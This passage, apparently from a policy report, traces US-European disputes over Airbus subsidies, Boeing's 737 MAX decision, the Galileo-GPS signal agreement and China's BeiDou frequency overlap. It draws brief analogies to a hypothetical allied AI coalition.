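Washington restricted some aircraft technology during Airbus's first years. In September 1972 it refused to let General Electric share the core of a bomber engine with the French state company Snecma for a joint civil engine. After discussing the matter with President Georges Pompidou in Iceland in 1973, President Richard Nixon allowed the project on condition that General Electric made the core in the United States. The engine, the CFM56, later powered both the Boeing 737 and the Airbus A320. The refusal concerned a military secret, and making the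 core in the United States removed most of the objection. Washington did not similarly restrict the A300's American engines to stop Airbus.

In 1979 the United States, the European Community and other countries signed the Agreement on Trade in Civil Aircraft. They abolished tariffs on civil aircraft, engines and most parts, and promised not to press airlines unreasonably to buy from particular suppliers. The agreement was vague on subsidies and set no limit on launch aid. Governments accepted that general subsidy rules applied to aircraft and said they would try to avoid harming trade, but they also acknowledged that official support for the industry was widespread.

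The compromise suited both sides in 1979, when Airbus was still small and American manufacturers wanted open markets. It became harder to maintain after the A320 appeared in the 1980s, because that aircraft competed directly with Boeing's best-selling 737. American officials pressed European governments for tighter rules and considered a complaint under Section 301, the trade law they used against Japan in that decade. They also challenged the German exchange-rate guarantee under the world trade rules of the time, and in early 1992 an international panel found that the guarantee was a prohibited export subsidy.

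That July the United States and the European Community signed a bilateral agreement with numerical limits:

- A government could provide direct support for up to 33% of the cost of developing a new large aircraft. The company had to repay the money with interest within 17 years.
- Indirect support, such as the benefits to civil aircraft from military or space research, could not exceed 3% of a country's annual civil aircraft sales, or 4% of the sales of any one company.
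- Governments could no longer subsidise production.

The 33% limit mainly affected Airbus, and the limit on indirect support mainly affected Boeing. The United States had accepted that European governments would continue to help pay for new airliners, and Europe had agreed to cap that help. Earlier commitments to existing aircraft remained in force.

Douglas Irwin and Nina Pavcnik (2004) estimated that prices of wide-body aircraft rose by about 3.7% after the 1992 agreement, which is consistent with a 5% increase in the cost of building each additional aircraft. The result is plausible because the agreement banned production subsidies, which lower the cost of each aircraft. Launch aid affects prices less directly, since the company has already spent it before selling any aircraft. The exact figure is uncertain because it comes from a statistical model of demand and the early 1990s were also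 a bad time for airlines. Still, it suggests that before 1992 the subsidies had been saving money for airlines, including American ones.

### The WTO cases and the tariffs, 2004 to 2020

The 1992 agreement lasted twelve years. Airbus delivered more aircraft than Boeing for the first time in 2003 and soon afterwards sought launch aid for the A350, a competitor to Boeing's new 787. In October 2004 the United States withdrew from the agreement and filed a WTO case against European support for Airbus, and the EU filed one against American support for Boeing the same day. The US government argued that Airbus no longer needed help to enter the market, while European officials thought that Boeing wanted to change the rules because it was losing.

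Both sides won important parts of their cases. In 2011 the WTO's Appellate Body, its highest court, upheld a finding that launch aid had given Airbus better terms than a commercial lender would have offered and had caused Boeing to lose sales. It did not ban launch aid as such, and it rejected a finding that some A380 loans were prohibited export subsidies. In 2012 it found that Boeing had received unlawful help through research contracts from NASA and the Pentagon and through tax breaks, including some from Washington state. A lower panel had put this support at no less than $5.3 billion between 1989 and 2006.

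The two sides then spent years arguing over whether they had complied. The Appellate Body ruled in 2018 that the EU had not corrected its support for the A350 and the A380. In 2019 it ruled that Washington state still gave Boeing an unlawful tax rate.

These rulings allowed each side to retaliate. According to Air Freight News, the WTO authorised the United States in 2019 to impose tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year, and the EU in 2020 to impose tariffs on $4 billion of American goods a year. In October 2019 the United States imposed tariffs of 10% on European aircraft, which it later raised to 15%, and of 25% on products such as cheese, wine and Scotch whisky. In November 2020 the EU imposed tariffs on American aircraft, spirits, tobacco and other goods.

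The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) handled the American tariffs under Section 301. Its list of notices, *Section 301-Large Civil Aircraft*, shows that it changed the tariffs in February 2020, August 2020 and January 2021. Officials could keep pressure on each government that had financed Airbus by moving tariffs between countries and products. The cost fell largely on farmers, distillers and American airlines that had ordered European jets.

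Under this pressure, Washington state repealed Boeing's tax break in 2020, and France and Spain agreed to charge Airbus a market interest rate on their A350 loans. The tariffs remained. By then Airbus was 50 years old and had a backlog of thousands of orders, so tariffs could change its financing terms but not force it out of the market.

The Pentagon was ready to bandwagon with Airbus while another part of the US government was suing over its subsidies. In February 2008 the US Air Force chose a refuelling aircraft based on the Airbus A330 for a contract worth about $35 billion. Boeing protested, and a congressional watchdog found errors in how the Air Force had compared the bids. Boeing won a new contest in 2011.

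A dispute over an AI pole would probably not follow the WTO cases exactly, because WTO subsidy rules apply to goods and companies sell access to AI models mainly as a service. Section 301 covers services too, so Washington could retaliate against subsidised AI without waiting for a WTO ruling.

### The 2021 truce and its end date

In March 2021 the United States and the EU suspended the tariffs for four months. On 15 June they announced a longer truce, which USTR (2021) set out in eight principles. Each side would suspend its tariffs for five years. Each also intended to finance its aircraft maker on market terms and to award research money through "an open and transparent process". Trade ministers would consult at least once a year. Britain, which had left the EU, reached a parallel understanding on 17 June. The US suspension began on 4 July for British goods and on 11 July for EU goods,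 according to USTR's *Suspension of Action* (2021).

Concern about China helped bring the two sides together. Both expected competition from subsidised Chinese aircraft, and they agreed to share information on Chinese state support and coordinate investment screening. President Joe Biden emphasised this joint effort in his *Statement on the Tariff Suspension Agreement With the European Union*.

The 2021 text was looser than the 1992 agreement. It listed intentions but set no percentage limits on support and no formula for a market interest rate. Air Freight News reported that a senior USTR official did not regard a more detailed subsidy agreement as a necessary goal. The vague wording made the truce easier to sign but left room for a new dispute over what counted as market terms.

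The EU's five-year tariff suspension was due to end on 10 July 2026. A month earlier, Euronews (2026) reported that talks on an extension were continuing and that USTR planned to decide in July whether to act under Section 301. On 6 July the European Commission adopted a regulation that continued the suspension of its own tariffs from 11 July. According to Gafta's circular for grain traders, *EU-US Boeing Airbus dispute*, it did so because the United States had not brought back its tariffs and circumstances had not changed substantially. The Commission set no new end date but will keep the suspension under review. The British government confirmed in a *Notice on the cooperative framework for Large Civil Aircraft* (2026) that its arrangement with Washington also continued.

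In *The EU-US trade deal*, the Commission describes the result as an indefinite extension of the truce. The American commitment is less clear, because USTR issued no press release about an extension in June or July and the EU's regulation binds only the EU. The truce was still holding in practice on 27 October, when *US official warns EU Airbus loan puts trade deal at risk* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report carried by Naharnet, noted that neither side had reimposed tariffs.

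President Donald Trump had meanwhile opened another route to tariffs. In a proclamation on 9 July 2026, he accepted his commerce secretary's finding that imports of commercial aircraft, engines and parts threatened national security (Federal Register, 2026). The finding covers imports from any country and does not depend on proof of a subsidy. Trump ordered negotiations with trading partners and imposed no immediate tariffs, but he reserved the right to take other measures. His officials must report on the talks by early January 2027.

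A large loan then put the truce in doubt. On 29 June the European Investment Bank (EIB), which belongs to the EU's member states, announced €3 billion ($3.4 billion) for Airbus's research and development, the bank's largest corporate loan to date. Shelton (2026) reported in *EIB announces largest-ever loan* that the money would support civil and military work until 2030 and that the bank had already signed for the first €1 billion. The EIB's president, Nadia Calviño, said the bank was using its full power to strengthen Europe's "technological autonomy".

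Boeing complained to USTR within weeks. According to a Reuters report carried by GDN Online, Boeing wrote to ask for a full account of the terms and pointed out that the EU had decided to extend the truce only four days before the announcement. Boeing also suspected that the money would help pay for a successor to the A320, which Airbus plans to start developing around 2030.

Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, took up the complaint in *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty*, where he connected the loan to EU fines on Google and accused the EU of targeting the most competitive American companies. On 26 October he said that he still had no details of the loan and warned that it might violate the truce. *The U.S. and EU could break their tariff truce* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes how a failure of the truce could spread to the wider trade deal of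 2025, with a return to higher American tariffs and European retaliation against more than $100 billion of American goods. Airbus has much to lose, because that deal exempts European aircraft and parts from the 15% tariff that the United States charges on most EU exports.

The EU replied the next day that the loan supported a broad research programme and was not launch aid for a new aircraft. It promised to give USTR the necessary information. The EIB called the loan a normal one that carried interest. Airbus's finance chief, Thomas Toepfer, praised its "highly competitive terms" in a statement reproduced by Euronext. That phrase could describe either a good commercial offer or a subsidised one. The interest rate, the security for the loan and any link between repayment and sales would show which it was. As of 19 November, USTR's list of press releases contained nothing further about Airbus.

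In this latest round, Washington objected to cheap public finance for Airbus and threatened tariffs while continuing to negotiate, much as it had in 1992 and 2004. It now has more ways to retaliate, and Greer has been willing to link aircraft to unrelated disputes over technology companies. If members of an AI pole financed it with a public bank loan, they could face the same demand to disclose the terms.

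### Boeing's haste and the 737 MAX

The clearest case of acceleration in this history came from Boeing. In early 2011 the company was leaning towards replacing the 737, which dated from the 1960s, with an entirely new aircraft. In December 2010 Airbus had announced the A320neo, a version of the existing A320 with new engines that would cut fuel use by about 15%. Airlines ordered it in large numbers.

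In July 2011 American Airlines, which had been buying its new jets only from Boeing, ordered 260 Airbus A320-family jets. It also ordered 200 Boeing 737s and wanted half of them with new engines, a version Boeing had not yet decided to make. Boeing's board approved that version, the 737 MAX, on 30 August. A new design would have taken several years longer, and Boeing risked losing more customers in the meantime. The timing and the terms of the American Airlines deal leave little doubt that the A320neo influenced Boeing's decision.

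The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software, known as MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

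In September 2020, the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported after an inquiry that competition with the A320neo had put Boeing under great financial pressure. This pressure led managers to cut costs, keep to the schedule and avoid slowing production. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, so managers had a strong reason to play down differences from the older 737, including MCAS.

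Besides competition, the staff blamed Boeing's mistaken assumptions about how pilots would react, its concealment of information from regulators and customers, and weak supervision by the Federal Aviation Administration, which had delegated much of the safety work to Boeing employees. Airbus was competing for the same orders and also put new engines on an old design, without a comparable failure. Competition explains why Boeing was in a hurry, but Boeing could have used two sensors and told pilots about the software and still kept to a fast schedule.

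Boeing also reacted late. When Boeing's board approved the MAX, Airbus was four decades old and had about half of the market. A company responds quickly when a competitor is about to take a major customer, and a new consortium with few orders doesn't pose that threat. If AI developers behave similarly, American laboratories would hurry only once an allied pole offered something their customers wanted to buy.

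The US government did not start a programme to build a rival to the A300 or the A320, although it had done so in response to Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France began to develop in 1962. President John F. Kennedy announced an American supersonic airliner in June 1963, one day after the news that Pan American World Airways had reserved places in the queue for Concordes. The government agreed to pay most of the development cost, and Boeing won the contract. Congress stopped the funding in 1971, after the government had spent about $1 billion and before Boeing had completed a prototype. Concorde had threatened American leadership in what looked like the next generation of aircraft, while the A300 was an ordinary airliner that American companies thought they could match themselves.

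## Galileo: from American opposition to the 2004 agreement

Galileo is the European Union's satellite navigation system. The EU began planning it in the late 1990s, when the American Global Positioning System (GPS) was already free worldwide. The US government at first argued that Galileo was unnecessary, but in June 2004 it signed an agreement that accepted an independent European system. In return, the EU agreed to signal designs that would let American forces jam Galileo in wartime without jamming their own signals.

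### Satellite navigation and selective availability

Each navigation satellite carries atomic clocks and broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. Three distances would be enough to find the receiver's position if it had a perfect clock, but receivers use cheap ones, and an error of a millionth of a second makes every distance wrong by about 300 metres. The receiver therefore uses at least four satellites to find four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error. The equation for satellite i is ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + cb, where ρᵢ is the measured distance, x and sᵢ are the positions of the receiver and the satellite, c is the speed of light and b is the clock error.

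The US Air Force launched the first GPS satellite in 1978, and the system reached full operation in 1995. It provides an open signal for civilians and encrypted signals for the armed forces of the United States and selected allies. In March 1990 the Pentagon began to deliberately degrade the open signal under a policy called selective availability, which limited civilians to an accuracy of about 100 metres. Constantine, a US Air Force officer, recounts in *GPS and Galileo* (2008) that the coalition in the Gulf War had so few military receivers that many of its troops used civilian ones, and the Pentagon had to switch the degradation off for the duration of the war.

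### Why Europe wanted its own system

The European Commission complained about dependence on GPS as early as 1994 and gave its reasons in 1998. Europe had no control over a system that would guide its aircraft and ships, and GPS did not perform well enough for every civilian use. The United States might also start charging for it before Europe had an alternative. European companies had only about 15% of their home market in satellite navigation and 5% of the world market, and the Commission feared they would miss out on future growth.

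In January 2002 the Commission's transport department gave two more reasons in an information note, published in Times Higher Education's *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo* (2002). The department expected all European weapons to rely on satellite navigation within 20 years, so Europe would lose its autonomy in defence without Galileo. It also complained that an American company would not sell decryption chips for military receivers separately, only complete receivers at 10 to 50 times the price. The Pentagon had replied that it could not intervene in industrial policy. The department thought that an American monopoly in such equipment could eventually threaten Airbus.

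Supporters of Galileo more often warned in public that the American military could switch GPS off. Lewis (2004), in *Galileo and GPS*, written for a Washington research institute, sees no chance of a shutdown over Europe. Americans therefore doubted the stated motive and suspected that Europe wanted commercial advantage, as with Airbus, or some control over American military operations. Lewis agrees that the basic reason was political and included distrust of the United States. President Jacques Chirac of France said Europe would become an "American vassal" if it did not pay for Galileo.

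### The American objections

The most urgent objection concerned the Public Regulated Service (PRS), an encrypted Galileo signal for police, security services and other government users. The EU planned to broadcast it in the same part of the radio spectrum as the M-code, a new military signal that the United States was adding to GPS. American officials feared accidental interference, but they worried more that in a war they could not jam the PRS without also jamming the M-code.

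American officials wanted to be able to jam Galileo because an enemy might use it to guide troops or missiles. China's decision to join the project in 2003 increased this concern, because the press reported that Beijing was interested in the Public Regulated Service (PRS), Galileo's encrypted service for government users. Lewis expected Europe to transfer little technology to China, but thought Chinese engineers would learn about navigation satellites by taking part.

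American companies also stood to lose sales. Galileo's private operator would have to earn money from paid services while GPS remained free. If it earned too little, the EU might make airlines or other customers use Galileo, or withhold the information that American manufacturers needed to build receivers for its encrypted commercial signal. This fear was reasonable, because the Commission had considered a €20 charge on every receiver sold in the EU and had suggested that some services might become mandatory.

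The Pentagon also thought Europe was wasting money it should spend on defence. The Kosovo campaign of 1999 had shown how poorly equipped many European forces were, and Galileo would duplicate a service the United States already provided. However, much of the public money came from transport and space budgets, and governments would not necessarily have spent it on their armed forces. DalBello, who headed a trade association for American satellite companies, reported estimates in *Paradise Lost* that the technical changes needed to cope with Galileo could cost the United States as much as Galileo itself.

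### How the two sides separated their signals

Navigation signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground. According to Constantine, a transmitter of less than one watt, broadcasting noise on the same frequencies, can stop a civilian receiver up to 25 kilometres away from tracking GPS. The older GPS signals, civilian and military, have most of their power in the middle of the band. The M-code has its power further out, so American forces can fill the middle with noise and still navigate. A PRS on the M-code's frequencies would have undermined this plan, because any noise strong enough to block the PRS would also have blocked the M-code.

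The Commission replied that only approved users could decrypt the PRS, and that a European political body would supervise it. It added that no country owned the frequencies. According to CORDIS's *Green light for Galileo draws cautious American reaction* (2002), international rules allowed Galileo to share them with GPS if it caused no harmful interference, and the EU calculated the interference with the military signal at less than 0.2 decibels, a change of under 5% in power. This answered the fear of accidental interference well, but it did not solve the jamming problem. Encryption would protect American troops only as long as Europe kept the PRS away from their enemies, and Washington wanted a safeguard it controlled itself.

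The solution was to move the signals apart within the band. GPS and Galileo both centre these signals on 1575.42 megahertz (MHz). A satellite encodes its signal as a rapid sequence of pulses called chips, and a faster chip rate spreads the power over a wider range of frequencies. A technique called binary offset carrier, or BOC, multiplies this sequence by a regular square wave, which splits the power into two bands, one above the centre and one below. Engineers write the design as BOC(m, n):

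- The middle of each main band is at 1575.42 ± 1.023m MHz.
- Each main band extends 1.023n MHz on either side of its middle.

The M-code is BOC(10, 5), so its bands are centred 10.23 MHz from the centre frequency. Under the 2004 agreement, the PRS became BOC(15, 2.5), so its bands are centred 15.345 MHz from that frequency.

| Signal | Design | Middle of main band or bands (MHz) | Range covered on each side of the centre (MHz) |
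|---|---|---|---|
| Existing GPS civilian signal | No offset | 1575.42 | 0 to 1.02 |
| New common civilian signal | BOC(1, 1) | 1574.40 and 1576.44 | 0 to 2.05 |
| GPS M-code | BOC(10, 5) | 1565.19 and 1585.65 | 5.12 to 15.35 |
| Galileo PRS | BOC(15, 2.5) | 1560.08 and 1590.77 | 12.79 to 17.90 |

The M-code and PRS bands still overlap at the edges, between 12.79 and 15.35 MHz from the centre frequency. But the M-code's power falls to zero at 15.345 MHz, the middle of the PRS band, so American forces can jam the middle of the PRS and lose little of the M-code. They can also jam the civilian signals of both systems while keeping the M-code usable, because its main bands begin about 3 MHz beyond the edge of the common civilian signal.

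That gap depended on a change to Galileo's open signal. The Commission had considered BOC(2, 2). Its main bands would have reached 4.09 MHz from the centre, and its weaker outer bands would have overlapped the M-code. U.S. Embassy Rome's *Galileo*, a confidential cable of August 2003, records that the chief American negotiator, Ralph Braibanti, told Italian officials the United States could not accept this. The Commission had suggested using filters or moving the American military signals instead, but Braibanti thought neither was likely to work. Gianfranco Aragona, a senior Italian diplomat, objected that Europe had to sell Galileo's services and should not have to settle for less robust signals.

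### From "unnecessary" to "independent but compatible"

President Bill Clinton's administration improved GPS for civilians before it began formal talks with the European Commission in October 2000. On 2 May that year it ended selective availability, which in 1996 it had promised to end by 2006. Civilian accuracy improved from about 100 metres to between 10 and 20.

On 1 December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defense secretary, wrote to EU defence ministers, asking them to pass on his concerns to their transport ministers, who were due to vote on Galileo's funding on 7 December. In the letter, quoted in AFP's *US Warns EU Above Galileo's Possible Military Conflicts* (2001), Wolfowitz wanted Galileo kept out of the M-code's spectrum and asked whether it would have "military features", but he also wrote that "acceptable solutions can be found". He was therefore asking for a different signal,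 not the end of the project. Because of the letter's timing, the Commission suspected that Washington wanted to delay the decision and protect its monopoly on secure navigation.

The transport ministers failed to agree on 7 December, and an EU summit put the decision off until March. On 17 January 2002 a spokesman for the project said Galileo was "almost dead" and blamed American pressure and economic difficulties.

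American officials then argued openly against the project. In February Braibanti told Spanish journalists that Galileo was pointless and would cost at least twice the Commission's estimate of €3.25 billion, as Agence Europe reported in *United States continues to attack Galileo* (2002). On 7 March the U.S. State Department said in *Media Note Explains U.S. Position on GPS-Galileo* (2002) that the United States saw "no compelling need for Galileo", but offered to cooperate if Europe went ahead. Jonathan Faull, the Commission's chief spokesman, replied that the need was a matter for Europe. "We don't like monopolies," he added, according to Geospatial World's *EU rejects U.S. criticism of satellite project*.

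On 26 March the transport ministers unanimously released €450 million to develop Galileo. The American mission to the EU responded that the decision had always been Europe's to make and that Washington wanted Galileo and GPS to work together.

Lewis divides the American position into three stages. Until 2003 officials argued that an improved GPS made Galileo unnecessary. They then proposed making Galileo a "sub-constellation" of GPS. Finally they accepted two independent systems and tried to make them compatible. The change was more gradual than this, since the State Department had already offered to cooperate in March 2002. By July 2003 Braibanti was telling the Italians that the United States accepted Galileo "as a reality", but not its overlap with the M-code.

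American officials still lobbied member states separately. The embassy in Rome hoped for Italian help but concluded that "peeling" Italy away from the Commission's position would be difficult. Antonio Martino, the Italian defence minister, agreed with the Americans about the overlap but warned that his colleagues considered him too pro-American to be of much use. He also called Galileo a huge waste of money, unaware that Washington now supported it in principle. The visit to Rome was an attempted wedge strategy, but a limited one, since the Americans wanted Italy to help change the signals, not to leave the project. It had little success because Aragona kept to the Commission's position. The two sides reached a framework agreement in February 2004.

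### The terms of June 2004

The United States, the European Community and its member states signed the agreement in Ireland on 26 June 2004. The text, *Agreement on the promotion, provision and use of Galileo and GPS* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2011), describes Galileo as an autonomous civil European system. Its main terms were:

- Galileo would use the signal designs that protected the M-code. If either side later wanted to change its signals, the other had three months to raise concerns about national security or interference.
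- Galileo's open service and the next generation of American satellites, GPS III, would broadcast the same civilian signal, BOC(1, 1), so that one receiver could easily use both systems.
- Each side would consult the other before requiring anyone to use a particular system. They affirmed that they would not discriminate in trade, and each would let the other's manufacturers license the information they needed for encrypted commercial services.
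- Both would try to prevent hostile use of their signals while preserving service outside areas of fighting. The promise that the systems would not interfere with each other did not apply locally in areas of military operations.

The agreement did little about Chinese participation. It let Europe keep its foreign partners, but neither side could share the other's information with a third country without permission, and outsiders could join the working groups only if both sides agreed. The agreement did not address European defence spending.

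Both sides claimed success. The Commission announced that Galileo had become the "de facto world standard" for open signals, in a statement carried by Times Higher Education's *GALILEO and GPS will navigate side by side* (2004). The U.S. State Department's fact sheet *U.S.-EU Summit* (2004) emphasised that Galileo would not harm the ability of American and NATO forces to conduct navigation warfare. The Space Review's commentary *What's the frequency, Jacques?* called the outcome "an almost total victory for the Bush administration".

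On the signals alone, that commentary is close to the truth. Europe moved the PRS and gave up BOC(2, 2), while the M-code stayed where it was. The Commission's boast about a world standard was exaggerated, because the United States had proposed that both systems adopt BOC(1, 1). But the United States also gave up its aim of making GPS the world standard. Europe got an independent system with its own encrypted signal, which had been its main purpose.

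Japan had reached an agreement with Washington more easily in 1998. It planned a supplement to GPS that would improve reception in Japan and nearby parts of Asia, and the plan created no conflict over frequencies and included no military service. Washington has less to bargain over when an ally adds to an American system than when it builds a complete alternative. An AI pole that adapted American models for its members would resemble the Japanese project, whereas one that trained its own frontier models would resemble Galileo.

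### Did American pressure backfire?

A common lesson from Galileo is that American opposition made Europe more determined, as DalBello wrote in December 2002. Lewis criticises the Wolfowitz letter more specifically, because the Pentagon assumed that European defence ministries had as much influence over civilian policy as it had in Washington, when in most countries they did not. Lewis adds that such appeals often backfire when they seem heavy-handed, and that press reports suggested this might have happened with Galileo.

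The timing is consistent with this, since ministers approved the money less than four months after the letter. But they had been arguing about it for much longer. Mackenzie of Flight International reported that disputes over finance and management had delayed the decision three times since December 2000. Britain and the Netherlands confirmed their reluctance on 28 November 2001, three days before the date of the letter. The Commission threatened to abandon the project without an agreement, according to Agence Europe's *Commission threatens to give up Galileo project* (2001). Dombey (2002) reported in the Financial Times that in February 2002 the Commission and its consultants still could not convince doubtful governments that Galileo made commercial sense.

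The letter did not quickly unite Europe. Germany dropped its reservations by early March, but Britain, the Netherlands and Denmark still had theirs a few days before the vote. A compromise settled the matter. Agence Europe's *Galileo agreement, release of EUR 450 million funding package* (2002) reports that private companies could not join the body managing the project until the end of 2003, when ministers would also review the finances. Even after that agreement, Germany and Spain refused a deal in December 2002 on the European Space Agency's part in the programme, according to ESA's *Galileo* (2002). That dispute lasted until May 2003.

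The Commission's note of January 2002 fully supports neither version. The Commission used the letter to argue for a quick decision, so supporters of Galileo found American opposition useful. Yet it also warned that the letter was "muddying the waters", which suggests that they feared the opposition might succeed. The note was part of a campaign for Galileo, and its view of American motives is not impartial. The Commission also had a practical reason to urge haste, because under international rules Europe would lose its claim to the frequencies unless it launched a satellite by 13 February 2006.

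Lewis doubts that a friendlier American policy would have stopped Galileo. Washington could have given other countries more say over GPS, but this might not have satisfied Europe's desire for independence. American pressure probably gave Galileo's supporters a good argument, as the conditions on the Symphonie satellites had done for supporters of the Ariane rocket. The evidence does not show that this pressure changed the decision, because the governments already had strong reasons to build Galileo and their doubts were mostly about money and management.

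Pressure over the signals was more effective, partly because the Americans had something to offer. If Galileo worked smoothly with GPS, it could reach millions of existing users instead of having to find its own. The United States had much less power to stop the project itself because, as Lewis points out, Europe could build navigation satellites without American technology. An AI pole that relied on American chips would not have that protection against American opposition.

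### What Galileo did for GPS

Galileo probably helped to end selective availability early. Lewis attributes the decision partly to Galileo and partly to commercial users. Officials feared that deliberate errors made other countries doubt the United States as a supplier and gave them a reason to build their own systems. Clinton had already promised in 1996 to end the practice, before the EU decided to develop Galileo, so the project can at most have affected the date. The policy was also becoming less useful because American civilian agencies had set up ground stations that measured GPS errors and broadcast corrections, which let users with the right equipment cancel most of the degradation.

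There is less evidence that Galileo accelerated the rest of the GPS programme. The State Department's 2002 note described improvements worth more than $1 billion, including two new civilian signals, but Constantine traces the GPS upgrades to well before the Commission's first plans for Galileo. Lewis thought progress was too slow and uncertain to support the American claim that Europe did not need its own system. The Air Force launched the first satellite with a second civilian signal in 2005, two years later than the State Department had forecast. The first GPS III satellite did not fly until December 2018.

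Galileo was so late that it put little pressure on this schedule. In 2004 the Commission expected service to start in 2008 at a total cost of €3.2 billion. The plan for private companies to pay most of the deployment cost then collapsed, and the EU took over the funding. Galileo began initial services in December 2016, and its first full set of satellites cost about €10 billion.

Galileo had a clearer effect on the design of GPS. GPS III satellites broadcast a civilian signal based on the one agreed in 2004. Inside GNSS's *MBOC* describes how American and European engineers later refined the agreed signal together. In November 2018 the US Federal Communications Commission approved the use of Galileo signals in the United States, although the US government had once called the system unnecessary.

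## China as partner, customer and rival of Galileo and Airbus

China joined Galileo in 2003, while the United States still seriously objected to the project, and it has bought Airbus airliners since the 1980s. It also built BeiDou, its own satellite navigation system, and founded COMAC, a state company that makes airliners. Both cases suggest that Beijing joins, buys from or praises an allied project that looks independent of Washington, and also builds its own version. China's later conduct towards chip and AI coalitions can show whether this pattern holds.

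### Joining Galileo

The European Commission announced on 18 September 2003 that China would join Galileo as an outside partner, and the two sides signed an agreement the next month. *E.U.-China Partnership on the Galileo Satellite System* (Matias, 2007) puts the Chinese contribution at €230 million or more, but most accounts give €200 million. *China and Europe* (Times Higher Education, 2005) reproduces a breakdown from the Galileo Joint Undertaking, which managed the project's development. Under this breakdown, China would spend €70 million on its part in the development phase and the remaining €130 million later, through the private company expected to deploy and run the system.

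President Jacques Chirac of France wanted a "multipolar" world with less American influence, and China's membership in Galileo suited that aim. The European Commission wanted Chinese customers for the system. Matias thinks Beijing hoped to gain technology and to weaken American dominance in satellite navigation.

A Chinese government agency joined the Joint Undertaking in October 2004 and sent three experts to its Brussels office the following April. By April 2006 the two sides had signed contracts for eleven projects. China's contributions included search-and-rescue equipment for Galileo's first four test satellites.

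According to SpaceNews, China planned to spend almost all of the €200 million it pledged to Galileo at home, on ground stations and on an industry for navigation products. Its ownership stake required a deposit of only €5 million. The final amount spent is uncertain, but China probably did not spend much more than the €70 million meant for development, because the €130 million for deployment depended on a private operator, and the plan for one collapsed in 2007.

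The Joint Undertaking was due to close at the end of 2006. Its successor, the Galileo Supervisory Authority, would own the system and help oversee the PRS, Galileo's encrypted signal for government users. China and India had both asked to use the PRS. EU transport ministers began discussing China's role on 9 June 2006, and one European official told SpaceNews that they agreed China could not join the new authority.

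Officials expected to refund China's deposit, minus a share of expenses, and to do the same for Israel, which had paid the same amount. The rule therefore excluded every government outside Europe, although China had pledged far more than the others and had more reason to feel misled. The rule also removed one of Washington's main worries about Galileo.

### The dispute over frequencies

China launched three satellites for a regional BeiDou system between 2000 and 2003. In spring 2006 Chinese officials told European governments that they would build a global system, then known as Compass, with satellites in orbits similar to those of GPS and Galileo. They added its encrypted signal might use the same frequencies as the PRS and the M-code, the new American military signal.

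The signals would not have interfered with each other, but Europe would have faced the jamming problem that the PRS had once posed for Washington. SpaceNews described the Chinese plan as a copy of France's failed idea of putting the PRS on the M-code's frequencies. The overlap also threatened Galileo's finances. The companies negotiating to run Galileo needed €600 million a year in revenue and expected about 20% of it to come from government users of the PRS. Those users might pay less for a signal they could not fully protect.

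Europe and China disagreed about what compatibility required. The European Commission's *European GNSS Compatibility and Interoperability* defines compatible systems as ones that neither interfere with each other nor harm national security. To the Commission, the second condition meant keeping the PRS apart from all other signals. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, considers only interference. Europe launched a test satellite in December 2005, sixteen months before China put one into a similar orbit, but launching first did not give Europe the right to make China move its signals.

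In February 2008 Chinese officials said they had not made a final choice of frequencies and were willing to negotiate, according to SpaceNews. By the end of that year they were refusing to change their plans. Yin Jun, an official at China's science ministry, admitted in March 2009 that the talks had made "no concrete progress". He told a conference in Munich that Chinese engineers had been too busy building the system to spend much time on the negotiations, SpaceNews reported. Shen Dingli, a security scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *China asserts itself in GPS turf war* that Europe would have to offer good compensation, and that China would not trade the frequency at all if the frequency had unique military advantages.

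Europe had little to offer China, unlike the United States in 2004. Galileo had no operational satellites, and Europe had just denied China a seat on Galileo's governing body. Washington also declined to press Beijing on Europe's behalf, according to The Space Review's *Galileo and the Chinese*. Europe could not easily move the PRS either, because an American official warned that this would almost certainly reopen the 2004 agreement.

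By October 2012 China had eleven navigation satellites in orbit and Europe had two. They had agreed in September to discuss the problem under ITU rules, but an ITU official told SpaceNews that the organisation could do little more than provide a forum. An industry official suggested to SpaceNews that Europe might increase the power of the PRS, but said China would do the same.

The signals China eventually broadcast show how the dispute ended. The encrypted signal on its third-generation satellites uses the BOC(14, 2) design and has the same centre frequency as the PRS. This design centres the signal's two main bands 14.32 MHz above and below that frequency, and each band extends 2.05 MHz on either side of its middle.

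| Signal | Lower main band (MHz) | Upper main band (MHz) |
|---|---|---|
| Galileo PRS | 1557.52 to 1562.63 | 1588.21 to 1593.32 |
| Second-generation BeiDou, open and encrypted | 1559.05 to 1563.14 | None |
| Third-generation BeiDou, encrypted | 1559.05 to 1563.14 | 1587.70 to 1591.79 |

China kept the overlap. If European forces jammed China's newer encrypted signal, the noise would also cover about 70% of each main PRS band, including its middle, but only about 30% of each main M-code band, at the outer edge where the M-code is weak. The United States therefore had less to lose than Europe, which may help explain why it did not take Europe's side.

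The two sides did better with civilian signals. China's newer satellites broadcast an open signal that spreads its power across frequencies in the way American and European engineers agreed on in 2006, so one receiver can easily use all three systems. Inside GNSS's *Inside Galileo* explains that researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing devised their own way of generating this signal, partly to avoid patents on the Western design.

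### Why China turned to its own system

Many observers thought China was reacting to an insult. Shen said that Europe had not treated China as an equal and had made China realise that it did not much need Galileo. Eric Hagt, an analyst at a Washington research institute, told The Christian Science Monitor that this treatment "really moved the Chinese schedule ahead". He also wondered whether China had chosen its frequencies in revenge. At a Brussels meeting described in Inside GNSS's *Brussels View*, a Commission official acknowledged that Chinese participation in EU research had fallen in all areas after the quarrel. Gongling Sun, who represented a Chinese state space company in Europe, said more calmly that "we were invited, and then we were uninvited."

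The resentment seems to have been real, but even without it China had a military reason to choose those frequencies, because they made it harder for European forces to jam BeiDou. Several European officials suspected at the time that China was also using the threat of an overlap to bargain for access to the PRS.

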